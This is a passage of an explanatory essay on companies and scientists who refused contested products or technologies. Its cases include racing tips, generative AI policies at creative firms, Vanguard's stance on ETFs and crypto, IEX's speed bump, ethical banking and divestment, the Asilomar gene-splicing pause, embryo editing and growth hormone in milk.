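George Cadbury, a Quaker chocolate manufacturer, bought into London's *Daily News* in 1901 and soon controlled it. He thought betting ruined working families, so the paper stopped printing racing tips, which were a contested product rather than a technology. Other papers kept printing them, and readers could buy one for a penny or less.

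The ban's effect on circulation is hard to isolate. Sales grew later in the decade, but by then the paper had halved its price to a halfpenny and begun printing in Manchester as well as London. It kept losing money, and Cadbury's fortune let it keep a ban that a poorer owner might have had to drop.

Around 1910 the Cadburys and another Quaker chocolate family, the Rowntrees, became part-owners of *The Star*, a London evening paper that printed racing tips before and after the purchase. Opponents who already mocked the families' newspapers as the "cocoa press" could now call the owners hypocrites. Cadbury argued that the tips would appear whoever owned *The Star*, and that it was better for the paper to support peace and social reform than to oppose them. He was probably right about the tips, but the purchase made the *Daily News* rule look like one paper's house style and gave other editors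 no reason to copy it. Racing tips remained an ordinary part of British popular newspapers.

### Refusing generative AI

Some creative companies have made similar choices about generative AI, which produces pictures, text or music on request. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, stopped accepting AI-generated pictures in 2022, citing unresolved questions about copyright. The next year it began selling an image generator trained on pictures it had the right to use, and promised to share revenue with the photographers. Getty therefore objected to how rivals had obtained their training material, not to the whole technology, and it could offer its own library as a substitute.

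Getty's control of that library did not stop other developers, who trained their models on pictures from across the web. Getty sued one of them, Stability AI, in London. During the trial, Getty dropped its main claim about training, partly because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain, and in November 2025 the High Court rejected most of what remained. Getty's generator shows that a company can build one from licensed pictures, but the ruling did little to make others do the same.

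In 2024 the chief executive of Procreate, a drawing app for the iPad, promised to keep generative AI out of its products. Many illustrators applauded, and the promise may have gained Procreate customers, since many of its users resent AI pictures. Adobe had already put image generation into Photoshop, so artists who wanted it could easily get it.

Bandcamp, where musicians sell directly to listeners, announced in January 2026 that it would not allow music made wholly or largely by AI. Unlike Procreate's, this rule requires someone to judge how each disputed track was made. Both companies are privately owned, so outsiders can't easily see how their refusals have affected sales. Bandcamp can keep its own shop the way its customers like it, but a musician it turns away can still upload the same track to a larger streaming service.

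## What happened to financial firms that stayed out of new products?

Refusing to offer a product is hard in finance, because savers can open an account elsewhere in an afternoon. Unlike the Quaker manufacturers or Mozilla, financial firms that refused have tended to do so because they thought a new product would hurt their own clients.

### Vanguard and exchange-traded funds

Vanguard, which John Bogle founded in the 1970s, became known for index funds, which hold all the shares in a market index such as the S&P 500. Investors in an ordinary mutual fund buy and sell through the fund company at a single price set each day after the market closes. An exchange-traded fund (ETF) can hold the same shares, but its own shares trade on a stock exchange, so investors can buy and sell them throughout the trading day.

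In 1992 Nathan Most of the American Stock Exchange asked Vanguard's Jack Bogle to let him build an ETF on the firm's S&P 500 fund, and Bogle refused. Tuckwell's *Jack Bogle never liked ETFs. Here's why* quotes a book passage in which Bogle called trading "a loser's game for investors and a winner's game for brokers". If one trader beats the market, another must fall behind it, and both pay the broker, so traders as a group lose. Bogle's motive was fiduciary, and Vanguard was better placed than most firms to act on it because its funds own the company, so no outside shareholders were asking for the profit.

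Two weeks later, Most took the idea to State Street in Boston, according to InvestmentNews' *Why John Bogle is both gratified and terrified by Vanguard's success*. State Street listed America's first ETF in 1993. Canada already had one in 1990, so ETFs would probably have reached American investors soon even if State Street had also said no.

Bogle stepped down as chief executive in 1996, and Vanguard began selling ETFs in 2001. Gus Sauter, who ran its index funds, had developed them. *Inside Vanguard* describes Bogle returning from a month at Lake Placid and bellowing at Sauter across the crowded cafeteria entrance.

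The nine-year wait seems to have done Vanguard very little lasting harm. At the end of July 2026 BlackRock had 28.8% of the assets in American ETFs, Vanguard 28.7% and State Street, which got the idea Vanguard turned down, 13.2%, according to figures in Basar (2026), *Vanguard Nears BlackRock for Top Spot in U.S. ETF Assets*. Vanguard had briefly taken first place in June. The wait did little harm because the market was still small when Vanguard entered it. Americans had less than $100 billion in ETFs in 2001, and by August 2026 they had $16.36 trillion, according to ETFGI's *ETF Industry in the United States Reports Record Assets of US$16.36 Trillion* (2026). Vanguard had also patented a way of making an ETF a class of shares in an existing mutual fund, which lowered investors' taxes, and rivals could not copy it until the patent expired.

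Bogle's refusal did not discourage trading. He wrote in his *Memo to Veterans and Principals* that in March 2015 State Street's fund held $190 billion and investors traded more than $20 billion of it every day, enough to turn over the whole fund in under ten trading days. He added that broad ETFs were fine "as long as investors don't trade them", and Vanguard's customers have mostly held theirs for the long term. They may already have been patient investors, but Vanguard probably did more for Bogle's cause by selling cheap ETFs to long-term savers than it had by selling none.

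Vanguard did change the industry's norm on fees, but it did so by undercutting competitors, which a firm can't do in a market it stays out of. Its ETFs charge an average of 4 basis points (0.04%) a year and BlackRock's charge 16 (0.16%), according to Financial Planning's *Vanguard ends BlackRock's 20-year run atop U.S. ETF market* (2026). At BlackRock's average, Vanguard's ETF investors would pay about $5.4 billion more a year, although part of the fee gap exists because BlackRock sells more specialized funds. WTOP's *5 Biggest ETF Brands and Their Issuers* (2026) credits Vanguard's repeated cuts with helping to push competitors' fees down.

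### Vanguard and cryptocurrency funds

Vanguard's next well-known refusal lasted 23 months. In January 2024 American regulators allowed ETFs that directly hold Bitcoin, a cryptocurrency. Vanguard, which is also a broker, would not let its customers buy them. It also removed funds based on Bitcoin futures, which are contracts to buy or sell at a set price later. The motive was again duty to clients. According to Finance Magnates' *Wall Street's Biggest Crypto Skeptic Vanguard Abandons Hardline Stance on Bitcoin ETFs*, a Vanguard executive explained that crypto assets "have no inherent economic value, generate no cash flow" and could make a portfolio needlessly volatile.

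About six months later Salim Ramji became chief executive. He had run the ETF business at BlackRock, which sells a large Bitcoin fund (*Vanguard To Allow Trading Of Crypto ETFs On Its Platform*, 2025). On December 2, 2025, Vanguard began letting American customers trade other companies' funds holding Bitcoin, Ether, XRP and Solana. It still sells no crypto funds of its own and does not allow trading in funds tied to memecoins, tokens whose value comes mostly from jokes and hype.

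Andrew Kadjeski, Vanguard's head of brokerage and investments, said that crypto funds had by then been tested. That addresses whether the funds would work, but Vanguard had objected to what they held, and Bitcoin generated no more cash flow in 2025 than in 2024 and was no less volatile. Bloomberg's *Vanguard Relents on Crypto ETFs, Will Allow Them on Its Platform* (2025) reported that crypto had lost more than $1 trillion in value since early October. Demand for the funds had grown, and Fortune's *Vanguard has a change of heart on crypto* (2025) concluded that Vanguard could no longer pass up the business.

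Vanguard did not obviously suffer, though. Its ETFs gained ground on BlackRock's overall between 2024 and 2026. Customers who wanted Bitcoin could keep their index funds at Vanguard and open a second account elsewhere, which limited both the damage to Vanguard and what its refusal could achieve. Bitcoin funds spread quickly without Vanguard, and there is no sign that other big brokers treated its refusal as a standard.

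### IEX's speed bump

Stock exchanges make money by selling fast connections to trading firms. IEX, founded in 2012, would not sell a speed advantage. It delayed every incoming order and every outgoing reply by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second).

The delay came from distance. WatersTechnology's *IEX Hits Back at NYSE, Nasdaq* describes 61 km between the point where customers connect and the computer that matches their orders. Light takes about 300 microseconds to travel that far through optical fiber, and equipment accounts for most of the remaining delay.

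To see why this helps, suppose a pension fund has an order on IEX to buy a share halfway between the best prices anywhere, $10.00 from buyers and $10.02 from sellers, so it would pay $10.01. Then the prices on another exchange drop to $9.98 and $10.00. A fast trader sees this first, buys at $10.00 and tries to sell to the pension fund at $10.01 before IEX has noticed the change. But IEX delays the trader's order and not its own price feed, so by the time the order arrives, IEX has moved the fund's price to $9.99 and the trade is no longer profitable.

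IEX wanted to protect long-term investors, which was also its main selling point as a newcomer. Michael Lewis's book *Flash Boys* made it famous in 2014. The established exchanges objected when it applied to become a full exchange, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved it in June 2016 (Reuters, *SEC Approves New National Stock Exchange To Rival NYSE, Nasdaq*, 2016).

IEX has grown slowly. It handled 1 to 1.5% of trading in 2016, according to Flanagan (2016), *Speed Bump Wars Ahead?*, and around 4% a decade later, according to IEX's *Closing Time* (2026). IEX also reports an 8.6% share of trading on exchanges for the third quarter of 2026, but more than half of American share trading now happens elsewhere, for example inside brokers' own systems.

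Within a year of the SEC's approval, three exchanges had filed plans for similar delays or order types, according to WatersTechnology's *Slowdown Showdown*, and some of the exchanges planning them had objected to IEX's application. The closest copy was at NYSE American, a smaller exchange in the New York Stock Exchange's group, which introduced a 350-microsecond delay in 2017 and dropped it in 2019. In 2020 the SEC rejected a proposal by the exchange operator Cboe to slow only some orders. IEX made a short delay lawful and respectable, but exchanges still normally sell speed. Firms that depend on speed did not have to change, because they could trade everywhere else.

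IEX has since extended the idea to options, contracts that give the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. The SEC approved IEX's options exchange in September 2025, and the trading firm Citadel challenged the decision a month later. According to ValueTheMarkets' *IEX's New Options Exchange Marks a Turning Point in Trading* (2026), IEX planned to open the exchange on October 2, 2026.

### The Co-operative Bank

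The Co-operative Bank belonged to the Co-operative Group, a British retailer owned by its customers. In 1992, under Terry Thomas, the bank surveyed its customers about where their money should and should not go, and based its Ethical Policy on the answers. It promised not to finance human rights abuses, arms sales to oppressive regimes or the testing of cosmetics on animals, among other things. An early copy, *Our Ethical Policy*, lists the share of customers who supported each rule, which was between 83% and 88% for every ban on animal welfare grounds. The bank continued to survey its customers, and a later revision also ruled out financing companies whose main business was extracting fossil fuels.

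The bank lost some business because of the policy. Save Our Bank, a customers' campaign, says the bank has turned away more than £1 billion of business in total, and Blue and Green Tomorrow's *Co-operative Bank customers to have their say on ethical banking policy* gives £1.2 billion of refused lending. Over about 20 years, the second figure comes to £60 million a year, which is small compared with total British business lending. Most of those borrowers could presumably go to another bank.

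A cynic could say the Co-operative Bank's ethical policy cost it nothing. The Spectator's *The importance of ethical banking* jokes that no landmine manufacturer had ever walked into a branch to ask for a loan, and calls the policy clever marketing that won many customers. In the bank's 2021 poll, 83% of customers called the policy a key reason for banking there. So the motive was mixed from the beginning: the policy expressed the cooperative movement's values and gave a small bank something that bigger ones lacked.

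In 2013 the Co-operative Bank revealed a £1.5 billion shortfall in its capital, the funds that absorb losses. Much of the trouble came from property loans it had taken on with Britannia Building Society in 2009, which the bank's Ethical Policy did not cover. Hedge funds and other creditors took control, and the Co-operative Group gave up its last stake in 2017. The member-owned Coventry Building Society bought the bank in January 2025 (BankTrack, 2025).

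The policy outlasted all these owners. The Co-operative Bank's *Our values and ethics* says the bank still screens business customers and has turned one away over fossil fuels. Save Our Bank complains of mistakes but agrees that the bank kept to this policy. At Albright & Wilson, the refusal to make weapons depended on two directors and ended when they resigned. The Co-operative Bank had made its promise to its customers, and the hedge funds would have lost some of those customers if they had broken it.

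Britain's large banks did not let customers set their lending rules. Many banks around the world later stopped financing coal. In *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, Green and Vallee (2024) estimate that banks with coal policies had supplied 60% of the industry's debt. Green and Vallee attribute the wider move away from fossil fuels to pressure from activists, investors and regulators. The Co-operative Bank may have shown that such a policy was practical, but nobody seems to have traced a large bank's decision to it.

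### Do shunned companies pay more for capital?

Some investors refuse to own shares in companies whose business they think is wrong. Selling a share takes no money from the company, because the buyer pays the seller. But if enough people sell, the price falls, and the company raises less from each new share it issues. This raises its cost of capital, the return it has to offer the people who fund it, so some of its projects stop being worthwhile.

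*The price of sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009) studied American companies that make alcohol or tobacco or run gambling. Institutions held about 23% of their shares, compared with 28% at similar companies. The difference came from pension funds, universities and other bodies open to public criticism, so the motive was at least partly reputation. The shares were 15 to 20% cheaper than others relative to measures such as profits and assets. Even with tobacco companies excluded, they returned about 2.5 percentage points a year more than comparable shares, which suggests that shunning these companies raises their cost of capital.

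Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, put the effect of divestment at 0.44 basis points, more than 500 times smaller. Their formula depends on how much money shuns the "dirty" companies, how much of the market those companies make up, and how closely their shares move with everyone else's. A simple textbook model with the same ingredients gives

rise in cost of capital = P × d × s/(1 − s) × (1 − ρ²)

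where P is the extra return that shares pay over safe assets, d is the dirty companies' share of the market, s is the share of money that shuns them, and ρ is the correlation between dirty and clean shares. The investors who remain have to hold all the dirty shares, which is s/(1 − s) more than they held before. They can offset most of the added risk by holding fewer clean shares, which go up and down at nearly the same times. They need extra pay only for the part they cannot offset, 1 − ρ².

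Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that less than 2% of money shuns dirty companies, which make up about a quarter of the market. At 2%, with an illustrative market risk premium of 6% and an illustrative correlation of 0.93 between the returns of dirty and clean companies, the dirty companies' cost of capital rises by 0.41 basis points. If 80% of money shunned them, it would rise by 81 basis points. Berk and van Binsbergen also looked at companies entering or leaving the index behind Vanguard's social fund, the largest of its kind, and found little effect on their share prices.

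The two findings measure different things. Hong and Kacperczyk compared the returns of two groups of companies, and alcohol and gambling firms may differ from others in ways unrelated to shunning, such as the risk of lawsuits or a run of unexpectedly good profits. They also assume that too few indifferent investors will buy up cheap shares, while Berk and van Binsbergen think there are plenty. *The Price of Permission* (2026), a paper on shares that Islamic investors may hold, describes related work in which the effect depends on whether the abstaining investors are large enough and whether they set the price. It also notes that religious authorities use different rulebooks, so one may permit a share that another forbids.

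Norway's oil fund, which has more than $1 trillion, publishes a list of the companies it excludes. An official council recommends excluding those that violate ethical norms. *The stock market and corporate consequences of ethical exclusions* (Berle, He and Ødegaard, 2025) found that excluded companies' shares earned about 5% a year more than their risk explained, and that this premium disappeared once the fund lifted the exclusion. The fund probably did not cause the premium by itself, because share prices did not fall for long when it sold its shares or announced an exclusion. Only 14% of the exclusions have ended because a company reformed. Berle and colleagues find this puzzling, since reform looks like a way to get much cheaper capital.

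Managers may act on what they believe their cost of capital is, even if markets price it differently. In *Climate Capitalists*, Gormsen, Huber and Oh (2024) collected the figures executives gave on investor calls. Before 2016 the greenest and brownest companies reported about the same cost of capital, but since then the greenest have reported one 2.6 percentage points lower. Part of the gap arises because green companies tend to be larger and safer. The cause of the rest is unclear, since almost none of the managers surveyed said they adjusted the figure for greenness.

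Divestment might not make companies cleaner even if it raises their cost of capital. Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, find that dirty companies pollute more when their financing costs rise, while green companies change very little when theirs fall. If they are right, divestment that raised polluters' financing costs, as its supporters hoped, would increase pollution.

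Banks that refused to lend to coal companies had a much larger effect than investors who sold shares. Green and Vallee found that a one-standard-deviation increase in a coal company's exposure to banks' coal exit policies cut its yearly borrowing by 20%. Power plants whose owners were more exposed were more likely to close. In a draft, Green and Vallee estimated that the policies had prevented one gigaton of emissions, but they lowered the estimate to 0.62 gigatons in the published version, *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*.

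Other lenders replaced little of the lost lending because coal companies depend on large loans from banks that know them, and most of those banks had adopted policies restricting coal lending. When only a few banks pulled back from a group of borrowers, under a US government campaign called Operation Choke Point, other lenders replaced all of the lost lending. Earlier bank policies against mountaintop-removal coal mining had no effect, apparently because the banks did not follow them. Green and Vallee's result and Hartzmark and Shue's can both be true, because a company that pays more for a loan may cut spending on pollution controls, while one that can't get a loan may have to shut the plant.

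Divestment can also work by changing opinions, even when it moves little money, an effect that the model of exit and voice leaves out. In *Voice Through Divestment*, Becht, Pajuste and Toniolo found that when promises to sell fossil fuel shares went viral, share prices fell for all high emitters, including companies whose shares nobody had sold. Attention peaked before the wave of net zero commitments. After that, they argue, investors came to see divestment less as a moral statement and more as a way of managing risk.

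## Did biotechnology's voluntary pauses bind the firms that did not join?

In 1974, biologists asked one another to postpone certain gene-splicing experiments, and the pause held until official guidelines replaced it. Appeals since 2015 against editing the genes of future children have been less effective. A scientist in China announced the first births of gene-edited babies in 2018, and several American start-ups now hope to follow.

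### The gene-splicing pause

Gene splicing, also called recombinant DNA technology, joins a gene from one organism to a piece of DNA that another organism, usually a bacterium, can copy. As the bacterium multiplies, it copies the gene and may also make the protein the gene codes for, such as insulin.

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a tumor virus into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. When she described the plan at a summer course, an instructor called Berg to warn that the bacteria might spread harmful genes, and the laboratory dropped the experiment. Two years later another of Berg's students, John Morrow, worked with Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, to copy animal genes in bacteria. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025)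 recounts that Cohen and Boyer secured the patents on gene splicing, while Mertz moved to England and had little say in the debate her plan had started.

Berg had given up the same experiment but was a senior professor, and his influence grew. He chaired a committee of the National Academy of Sciences that in July 1974 asked scientists to postpone certain experiments until someone had assessed the risks. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to write guidelines. In February 1975 about 150 people, 60 of them from other countries, met at Asilomar in California and recommended stricter containment for experiments that seemed more dangerous. The day the meeting ended, an NIH committee adopted the meeting's draft statement as interim rules. The NIH issued full guidelines on June 23, 1976.

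Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a US bioethics commission, found no known violation of the voluntary pause. At least one large company, the drug maker Eli Lilly, observed it. Lilly's Johnson wrote in 1983 that his organization had halted its work until after the Asilomar conference, although most of the scientists invited there came from universities and government. The pause covered experiments but not commercial claims, and Stanford applied for its gene-splicing patent in November 1974, while the pause was in force.

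The 1976 guidelines applied to NIH's own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors, and NIH expected others to adopt them (NIH, 1976). Other federal agencies did, but companies working with their own money had no legal duty to comply. A government briefing, *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions*, states that no statute allowed the government to compel them. The government could instead offer faster handling of patent applications to firms that certified their compliance.

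*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson 1982), a briefing for Congress, reports that most companies chose to comply with the guidelines. Cook-Deegan thinks researchers feared the hazard at first and later feared losing public trust after a breach. Companies also had a political reason to comply. Several bills before Congress in 1977 would have regulated gene splicing, and one proposal would have stopped it until the risk was assessed, though none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Private laboratories did not have to report their experiments to NIH, so the lack of known violations is better evidence of compliance by universities than by companies.

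### Three attempts to make insulin

People with diabetes then relied on insulin from pigs and cattle. Three groups were trying to make bacteria produce insulin instead, and they reached the human version in very different ways.

Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard and a group at UCSF under William Rutter and Howard Goodman copied natural genes. They extracted RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions to the cell's protein-making machinery, and used an enzyme to turn it back into DNA. Biologists preferred this method because it taught them how genes work, according to *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* (Stern, 1995). But the NIH guidelines required P4 containment, the strictest of four levels, for using it with human genes, and few places outside military biological warfare laboratories had such containment.

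Genentech, which Boyer and the investor Bob Swanson founded in 1976, paid chemists to build the gene from its chemical units. This looked unpromising because Har Gobind Khorana's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had just finished an artificial gene that took 24 researchers nine years. Keiichi Itakura, a chemist at City of Hope, a medical center near Los Angeles, cut the time to weeks. The NIH guidelines did not cover cloning with synthetic DNA, so Genentech's researchers could work with minimal precautions in a leased warehouse without breaking the rules.

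The exemption made some sense as a safety measure, because a synthetic gene contains only what chemists put into it, while material from human tissue might carry something unexpected. Synthetic DNA was a substitute for natural genes, much as sesquisulfide was for white phosphorus in matches.

The UCSF group was the first to put a rat insulin gene into bacteria, and broke the guidelines in doing so. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich used a carrier, pBR322, that an NIH committee had approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. He destroyed the bacteria in March and repeated the work with a certified carrier, which Cook-Deegan describes as less safe than pBR322. The group announced its success in May without mentioning the breach, which *Science* magazine revealed in September. Investigations by UCSF and NIH led to no punishment. Years later, a federal judge in a patent case cast doubt on their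 findings.

Gilbert's group faced a local obstacle as well as the federal one. On the day NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard is, held a hearing on gene splicing. The next month it imposed a three-month moratorium, which it later extended, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. The council lifted it in early 1977. Harvard's own P3 laboratory was still unfinished in November 1978, so Gilbert had spent the past year using one at MIT, The Harvard Crimson (1978) reported. By the summer of 1978, his group had bacteria making a form of rat insulin.

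For human insulin the group went to Porton Down, a British military research center, with money from Biogen, a new biotechnology company that Gilbert was advising. The Harvard Crimson reported in October 1978 that the experiment was possible only in Britain because the rules there were looser. Access to a secure enough laboratory probably mattered more, since Porton Down was a high-containment site. In the DNA Learning Center interview *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, Gilbert describes a laboratory that the staff could sterilize completely if an alarm went off. After much of the work, the team found that a trace of dry rat DNA on a glass tube or plate had contaminated its human material. The team had cloned rat insulin again, and its month at Porton Down was over.

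Ullrich tried as well, at an Eli Lilly site in France, where the rules were slightly looser. His material became contaminated on the journey.

Genentech had practiced on somatostatin, a simpler human hormone, which its bacteria made in August 1977. It then built the genes for insulin's two protein chains separately, grew each in bacteria and joined the chains chemically. Stern dates the success to August 24, 1978, while Genentech's *Cloning Insulin* dates it to the early hours of August 21. The company had 12 employees at the time. Lilly signed an agreement to develop the insulin and later sold it. According to the US Food and Drug Administration, it has since almost completely replaced insulin from animals.

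### How much the rules decided

The containment rules gave Genentech an advantage, but it would probably have won the commercial race without them. Stern calls that race "entirely uneven". By the summer of 1978, Genentech's team could cut the insulin free from the attached bacterial protein for harvesting. Gilbert's group had no reliable way to do this and had not designed its bacteria to produce large amounts of insulin.

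Harvard had also lost time for reasons unrelated to regulation. Gilbert first assigned a graduate student to make bacteria produce the protein, but the student's approach did not work. After a more experienced researcher took over at the end of 1977, the group succeeded with rat insulin within six months.

Without the containment rules, Gilbert could have worked on the human gene in his own laboratory and started again the week after the contamination. Stern thinks that even the Porton Down trip, if it had gone well, might have produced human insulin at about the same time as Genentech did. UCSF may have lost more, because it had the rat gene more than a year earlier, but its researchers were mostly interested in questions that rat genes could answer. Without the rules, the universities might therefore have tied for scientific credit, but they probably still would not have won the product.

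The pauses did affect Genentech's choice of method. Stern lists speed and the wish to avoid costly regulation among the main features of the company's strategy. Genentech might have chosen synthesis anyway, because natural genes offered little to a company that wanted a product rather than an explanation of how genes work. Lilly observed the pause and lost nothing by it, because it could pay for the result that the younger company had reached.

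### Who kept control of the rules

Scientists who supported the pause wrote most of the rules that followed, and the rules changed as their opinions did. The NIH advisory committee that drafted the guidelines started from the Asilomar statement. It also included a skeptic, Charles Thomas of Harvard, who thought the dangers were imaginary. The public gained a larger role in December 1978, when NIH added 14 members to the committee, six of them from outside biology.

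| Date | Change to the guidelines |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | NIH reissued them with a procedure for revising them |
| January 1980 | Lower containment for some work with K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80% of studies |
| November 1980 | Containment lowered again |
| July 1981 | Work with K-12 and a few other hosts exempted |
| April 1982 | Further revision, still mandatory for institutions with NIH funding |

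Experience was the main reason for loosening the guidelines. Tests showed in 1977 that the carrier UCSF had used too early was safe, and by 1982 many people believed that the early estimates of risk had been exaggerated. Johnson of Eli Lilly wrote that experience "led inevitably" to looser rules around the world. His company stood to gain from them, but David Baltimore, a leading university biologist, also wanted looser rules. In 1981 he and a colleague proposed making the guidelines a voluntary code without penalties. The committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory.

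Historians disagree about how well the system worked. Cook-Deegan calls it a remarkable success. Yi sees UCSF's breach, in the middle of a commercial race, as a sign that nobody was regulating the technology effectively, and notes that by the late 1970s complaints about how rules and patents affected science were overshadowing worries about safety. The punishment of Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, supports Cook-Deegan. In 1980 Cline put recombinant DNA into two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, deliberately violating the guidelines and the rules protecting research subjects. He had to resign as head of his department and lost several grants, a penalty that worked because he depended on federal money.

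### Editing embryos

Most gene therapy changes cells in one patient's body, such as blood stem cells, and that patient's children don't inherit the changes. Heritable editing, also called germline editing, changes sperm, eggs or embryos before a pregnancy, so the child's descendants may inherit the changes.

Governments and funders opposed altering the DNA of human reproductive cells long before companies did. For years NIH's advisory committee declined to consider any proposal to do it, and Germany made it a crime. In 2015 Edward Lanphier, who ran the gene-editing company Sangamo BioSciences, and several colleagues published a request in *Nature* that scientists not do it. Their reasons included the fear that a public outcry would hold back treatments for existing patients, which were their business. They were therefore partly protecting a market, and they gave up very little, since none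 of them was selling edited embryos.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls, Lulu and Nana. He had edited their genomes with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to make the girls resistant to HIV. According to *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025), the Chinese government changed the law, and He served three years in jail. He has since returned to gene-editing research without government support.

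Calls for a moratorium followed (Fierce Biotech, *Gene editing leaders call for 10-year suspension of heritable human genome editing*). In 2019 companies developing gene therapies issued a joint statement against using heritable editing in patients. In May 2025 three bodies representing scientists, companies and others in gene and cell therapy asked for a ten-year worldwide moratorium (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). This call was advice to legislatures and had no legal force (BioNews, *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*).

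Start-ups were already working on embryo editing. In June 2025, Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* reported that Bootstrap Bio, a California company about 18 months old, was raising money to edit embryos, both to prevent inherited disease and to enhance traits parents want. In August, the entrepreneur Cathy Tie announced a company called Manhattan Project. She told NPR (2025) that she wanted to do the work "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". According to Piquard's *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (2026), a third company, Preventive, argues that editing an embryo is better than trying to treat a sick adult, when much of the damage is irreversible.

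The three professional bodies repeated their position in November 2025. Companies had said the technology was ready, but the bodies pointed out in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) that nobody had shown it could work without harmful side effects. Tie's first company closed, but she still launched Origin Genomics in New York in March 2026, promising to work only in the United States and under an independent ethics board.

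The technology has continued to advance outside these companies. Tangermann reported in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (June 2026) that scientists had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage, which worried others in the field.

American rules in late 2026 still prohibit the start-ups from editing embryos that could become babies. Origin is testing its methods on cells in the laboratory while it tries to show that the benefits outweigh the risks, according to Stein (2026), in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*. The Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group, says in *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* that Tie hopes to get around the federal ban with state "Right to Try" laws. States passed those laws to let seriously ill patients use unapproved treatments, and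 it is hard to see how an embryo would qualify.

Other countries are still deciding. South Africa's health research ethics council published guidelines in 2024 with a section on heritable editing, then withdrew that section in 2025 after scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates objected. The council began consulting again in October 2026, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026).

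### Why one pause is harder to hold than the other

NIH funded most of the research affected by the gene-splicing pause, so a university scientist who ignored the guidelines could lose a career's worth of grants, as Cline nearly did. Start-ups funded by private investors have no grants to lose. Congress has also barred NIH from paying for research that creates or destroys embryos, so embryo researchers were working outside its control long before CRISPR. Cook-Deegan describes how an earlier federal funding ban pushed research on test-tube fertilization into private clinics, where the government lost its most direct means of influencing the work. In 1997 he had heard that a pregnancy with a donor's mitochondria, which carry a few inherited genes of their own, was already under way at a private institution.

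The remaining constraints are criminal law and drug regulation, which are stronger than any rule that bound Genentech but apply only within national borders. Enforcement also comes late. He Jiankui went to prison after the children were born, whereas Ullrich could destroy his bacteria when he learned that he had broken the rules.

Scientists and companies badly wanted to splice genes, and they accepted the pause more easily because they expected it to be short. Cook-Deegan compares them to racing drivers, who will hold their positions for a few laps under a caution flag but would not accept a permanent limit on their engines. Genentech could also meet the demand for insulin with synthetic DNA. The pause on embryo editing has no stated condition for ending except the passing of ten years and the hope that safety and governance will have improved by then.

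Medical demand for embryo editing is weaker, which should help a pause hold. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) lists lack of medical need first among its reasons for waiting at least ten years. Parents at risk of passing on a disease can usually have several embryos made and screened, and choose a healthy one. Screening doesn't help couples who both have the same recessive disorder, because all their embryos will have it too, but such couples are rare. It also can't satisfy parents who want traits that none of their embryos has, and Bootstrap's plans include enhancement. Demand for enhancement could be much larger than medical demand, and better safety data would increase it.

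More people can also break a pause now than in the mid-1970s, when only a small group of scientists had mastered gene splicing. Most of them knew one another, and many had been invited to Asilomar. CRISPR is now a routine laboratory tool, and fertility clinics operate in most countries, so someone who ignores a pause needs only a willing clinic and couple. The companies that signed the 2019 statement can restrain themselves, but they can't control a founder who never joined them and whose investors are paying for the work they refuse to do.

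The industry's appeals may still have helped keep the law as it is. Legislators who hear gene therapy companies ask for a moratorium have less reason to believe that a ban would seriously set back medicine. But the American and German restrictions predate those appeals, and China tightened its law because of the births. In October 2026, the bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson called in *JAMA* for standards backed by credible international oversight, as *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) reported. No international body can yet enforce such standards on a company that moves to a country without a ban.

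## What happened when buyers and suppliers refused to take part?

Gene therapy companies had no leverage over the embryo-editing start-ups because the two did no business with each other. A firm has leverage if it buys a large part of an industry's output or is the only maker of something others need. When one of several competing producers abstains, its rivals replace most of the lost output. A sole supplier has no rivals to replace it, as other match manufacturers found while Diamond held the American patent on sesquisulfide. Sellers who lose their biggest customer may find nobody else who wants that much.

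A big buyer can also change what sellers make for everyone else. In a hypothetical example, a new potato saves farmers $4 a ton in pesticide, but some buyers refuse it, and farmers who end up with those buyers have to sell the crop as animal feed for $30 a ton less. Farmers choose their seed in spring without knowing who will buy the harvest, so the new potato is worth planting only if the chance of meeting a refusing buyer is below 4/30, or about 13%. Buyers with 15% of the market could therefore drive it out of the other 85%. If farmers could cheaply keep the two crops apart and knew which buyers would take each, the refusal would affect only the 15%.

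### Growth hormone in milk

Bovine growth hormone, or rbST, is a copy of a hormone that cows produce naturally, and farmers inject it to get more milk from each cow. In 1993 the FDA, the American drug regulator, approved a version made by Monsanto, a chemical and seed company. The agency concluded that the drug raised the risk of mastitis, an udder infection, but found no danger to people who drank the milk. Its findings therefore supported objections about the cows' health, although much of the public argument was about human health.

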